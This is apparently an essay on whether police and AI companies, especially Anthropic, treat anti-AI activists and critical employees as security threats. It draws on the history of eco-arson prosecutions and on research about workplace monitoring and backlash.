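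Prosecutors could reply that the arsonists caused tens of millions of dollars in damage and hoped to frighten companies and agencies into changing their practices, which is close to the ordinary meaning of terrorism. That argument is fair for the worst fires, but it is a poor defence of the indictment in California or the files on Greenpeace.

It is harder to say whether the prosecutions stopped the arson. In the figures from Chermak and colleagues, attacks dropped to a low level after 2005, the year of the first Backfire arrests. The arrests don't easily explain this drop, even though a few people had been responsible for so many of the attacks. The Family had broken up in 2001, and its members had apparently not set a fire in the four years before the FBI arrested them.

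If Operation Backfire reduced arson, it must have done so mainly by frightening other activists or making them distrust each other. That is plausible, because people often joined these groups through friends, and Ferguson had shown that an old friend might be recording the conversation.

The ELF's most common target had been new housing, and construction was also falling. American builders started about 2.1 million homes in 2005 and fewer than 600,000 in 2009, so arsonists who opposed suburban sprawl had far fewer targets. The yearly count of attacks had also swung sharply before, so it could have fallen regardless of what the FBI did. The incident data cannot separate these explanations.

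There was no wave of revenge attacks after 2007, which counts against the critics' prediction that harsh treatment reliably drives activists to violence. But incident data do not include people who gave up lawful protest. Five activists told a court that the 2006 act had made them do so. An appeals court ruled in 2014 that their fear of prosecution was too speculative for them to challenge the law, so it never decided whether the act had silenced anyone.

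### "Anti-tech extremism"

Some American police forces have started to view opponents of AI similarly. In late 2025 a fusion centre in Philadelphia, one of the offices through which local, state and federal agencies share intelligence, circulated a bulletin about AI data centres. The Intercept (2026), which obtained the bulletin, reported that the centre had reviewed online comments by critics of AI and concluded that the risk of physical violence was growing. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the centre described domestic violent extremists as "likely interested in targeting" data centres with physical or cyber attacks.

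The forecast had some basis, since someone shot at a councillor's home over a data centre a few months later. But angry comments are a poor way to predict who will turn violent. Many opponents of data centres are worried about electricity bills or noise, so police who collect their posts will mostly collect lawful opinions.

The Philadelphia bulletin seems to be part of a national pattern. Wired obtained more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centres. Information for Practice's *US Law Enforcement Warns of ‘Anti-Tech Extremism’ as AI Hatred Grows* says they show a shift towards surveillance of a worryingly broad category of people. It links the shift to a September 2025 presidential memorandum on political violence, which names "anti-Americanism" and "anti-capitalism" among the ideas behind such violence. According to Tom's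 Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’*, one intelligence and counterterrorism office warned that protests against AI could lead to civil unrest or attacks on data centres.

The same blurring has occurred with another technology. 404 Media obtained police bulletins about opponents of Flock, a company whose cameras photograph passing cars. The news outlet found that agencies were monitoring activists' social media accounts and trying to connect people who object to mass surveillance with vandals who destroy the cameras.

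The terrorism label fits some recent acts much better. US attorney Craig Missakian said the authorities would treat the firebombing of Sam Altman's home "as an act of domestic terrorism", according to Fortune (2026). Federal law defines domestic terrorism but has no general offence of that name, so the description would matter mostly at sentencing.

### Anthropic and the activists

In September 2026, several outlets reported that Anthropic was building a system to track activists who oppose AI. Boguslaw published the original report in *The American Prospect* on 9 September. The next day, Krištopaitytė (2026) noted in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* that the company lists activism as a "global threat".

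The evidence is real, though some of it is less dramatic than the headlines. In a podcast interview with two of Anthropic's security managers, one of them, Keon Ellison, described an executive's trip to a large city where a protest was planned. Samdesk, which sells alerts about emerging risks, gave Anthropic about an hour's notice that the protest would start earlier than expected. Anthropic changed the executive's route and used the hotel's service entrance. Most security teams would probably have done the same, and nothing in the story suggests that anyone investigated the protesters.

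The job advertisements are more troubling. Boguslaw quotes one for an intelligence specialist who would investigate threats including terrorism, crime and activism. Anthropic's advertisement for a more senior post, *Enterprise Threat Intelligence Lead, Global Safety, Intelligence & Security*, has almost the same list and adds "insider risk". Neither list distinguishes peaceful activists from violent ones. An analyst might watch only for violence or might keep files on peaceful campaigners, and the company does not appear to have said publicly which it intends.

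Anthropic also reports some people to the police. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* recounts a case from *The San Francisco Standard* in which a man told the company's chatbot, Claude, that he had bought a rifle and had Dario Amodei "in his sights". Anthropic told the police that he was going to kill everyone at the company, but it refused to give them the conversation, citing its own policy. The police did not arrest him, and he later said he had been joking. Reporting him was reasonable. Withholding the conversation may have protected his privacy, but the police had to judge the threat from the company's summary.

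Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told the *Standard* that AI companies could face serious liability if they stayed silent and a crime followed. As public hatred of the companies grows, he expects the companies to report too many users, including some who should never have come to police attention.

Anthropic did not respond to Boguslaw's request for comment. Ulaş (2026), in *Yapay Zekâ Devinden Tartışma Yaratan Hamle*, says the company rejects the allegations, but it does not seem to have published a detailed rebuttal. Its clearest explanation came earlier, in July, when it told *The Wall Street Journal* that it tracks "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process" to catch escalation early. The *Journal* reported that Anthropic's security staff had already been tracking several of the people involved in incidents the company reported to the police.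 This is some evidence that the process identifies relevant people, but its value also depends on how many harmless people are on the list, which nobody outside the company knows.

Anthropic has good reason to be nervous. On 15 April 2026, five days after the attack on Altman's home, a man followed an employee into its lobby. According to the *Journal*'s account, carried by The Currency, he showed a guard an envelope with an executive's name on it and said the executive was "going to be killed". He said he needed to warn someone, and the encounter ended without violence.

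### Could the response make violence more likely?

Veilleux-Lepage warns that treating opposition to AI as a security matter is likely to speed up escalation. Building on the idea of closed channels, he argues that police attention to peaceful critics does nothing about the harm they fear and gives them reason to think that even lawful protest will be held against them. He would rather governments addressed the grievances through regulation.

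This claim is theoretical. Veilleux-Lepage based his framework on historical analogies and early cases, and he says he has not tested it against representative data. Research on other conflicts gives it some support. Gary LaFree, Laura Dugan and Raven Korte examined six British measures against political violence in Northern Ireland between 1969 and 1992. They found more evidence of backlash than of deterrence, and only one measure, a large military operation in 1972, was followed by a clear fall in the risk of attacks. But deploying soldiers in Belfast is very different from issuing a bulletin about social media posts.

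The environmental cases are a closer comparison, but the evidence from them is mixed. SHAC's British activists became more threatening after a court jailed their leaders, but mostly retreated after the mass arrests of 2007. The American arsons declined. Repression probably pushes some people towards violence and frightens others away from it, and which effect is stronger may depend on whether the authorities target only arsonists or everyone who agrees with them.

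### When the critic is an employee

The categories in Anthropic's advertisement overlap. An analyst who tracks both "activism" and "insider risk" could list an employee under both for joining a march against the AI race. Yet that employee has made her views public, and Bartlett and colleagues found that protest was more common among the non-violent radicals they studied than among the terrorists.

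Suppose the company investigates her anyway. Security staff ask why she has been talking to an outside evaluator and want to see her phone. In addition to her disagreement about AI, she now has a complaint about how her employer has treated her, and most of the American cases of computer sabotage began with that kind of complaint. She will probably just resign, but her colleagues will draw conclusions from how she was treated, and they may already be wary of speaking to outsiders after the OpenAI dismissals.

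Research on workplace monitoring suggests that this resentment is real but usually modest. In a 2022 meta-analysis of 70 samples of workers, Rudolf Siegel, Cornelius König and Veronika Lazar found that electronic monitoring had a correlation of −0.10 with job satisfaction, 0.11 with stress and 0.09 with harmful behaviour at work, and almost none with performance. On average, monitored staff behaved only very slightly worse, and some of that difference may be because employers monitor the places where they already have trouble.

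Chase Thiel and colleagues gave about 200 American employees a set of tasks with an opportunity to cheat, and told half of them, chosen at random, that they were under electronic surveillance. Those who thought they were being watched cheated more. Thiel and colleagues' explanation is that monitored people feel less responsible for their own conduct. The effect was weaker among people who felt fairly treated. Cheating on a task is trivial compared with ruining a model, but an AI developer relies heavily on researchers to report their own mistakes, and it would suffer serious harm if they felt less responsible for being honest.

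Suspicion aimed at one group of staff may do more harm than monitoring everyone. From 2018 to 2022, the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. It prosecuted a number of university scientists, several of whom were cleared. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country, though worried scientists may have been more likely to respond. If safety researchers came to feel the same way about AI developers, some would probably leave, and companies would lose some of the people best able to notice that a model was dangerous.

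### The case for watching actions

A company still has to guard its systems. The CIA has erred through both too much suspicion and too little. In the 1960s its head of counter-intelligence, James Angleton, became convinced that a Soviet spy had penetrated the agency. His hunt never found the spy, and it damaged the careers of several loyal officers, whom the agency later compensated. Two decades later Aldrich Ames began selling secrets to Moscow. He continued for nine years, and at least ten of the agency's sources were executed. Ames drank heavily and had paid $540,000 in cash for a house, but the agency was slow to respond, which some former officers blame on revulsion against Angleton's methods.

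Monitoring can also work well if it focuses on particular acts. Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to flag suspicious transactions. Detectable theft fell by 22% and weekly revenue rose by about 7%, mostly because existing staff changed their behaviour. The software tracked activity at the till, so managers didn't have to guess which waiters were dishonest. Unlike restaurant theft, however, sabotage of an AI model is rare and may leave no record.

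An AI developer could follow the same principle by applying its logs and two-person control to everyone, including the chief executive, so that no one is singled out as a suspect. The company could tell staff what it records and who may read it, without revealing how it detects tampering. A 2023 meta-analysis by Daniel Ravid and colleagues found that workers had better attitudes to monitoring when it was more transparent and less invasive, although all forms of monitoring raised stress.

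The weakness of this reply is that records remain available after they have served their original purpose. A log that shows who altered a dataset can also show who opened a document before a journalist wrote about it, and an executive under pressure will want to look. Staff therefore need to know both what the records contain and how the company is allowed to use them. Anthropic's plan to search its central records for "concerning behavior by insiders" could mean looking for people who bypass an approval, or for people who talk to critics of the company. Its employees would probably accept a search for bypassed approvals much more readily than a search for contact with critics.
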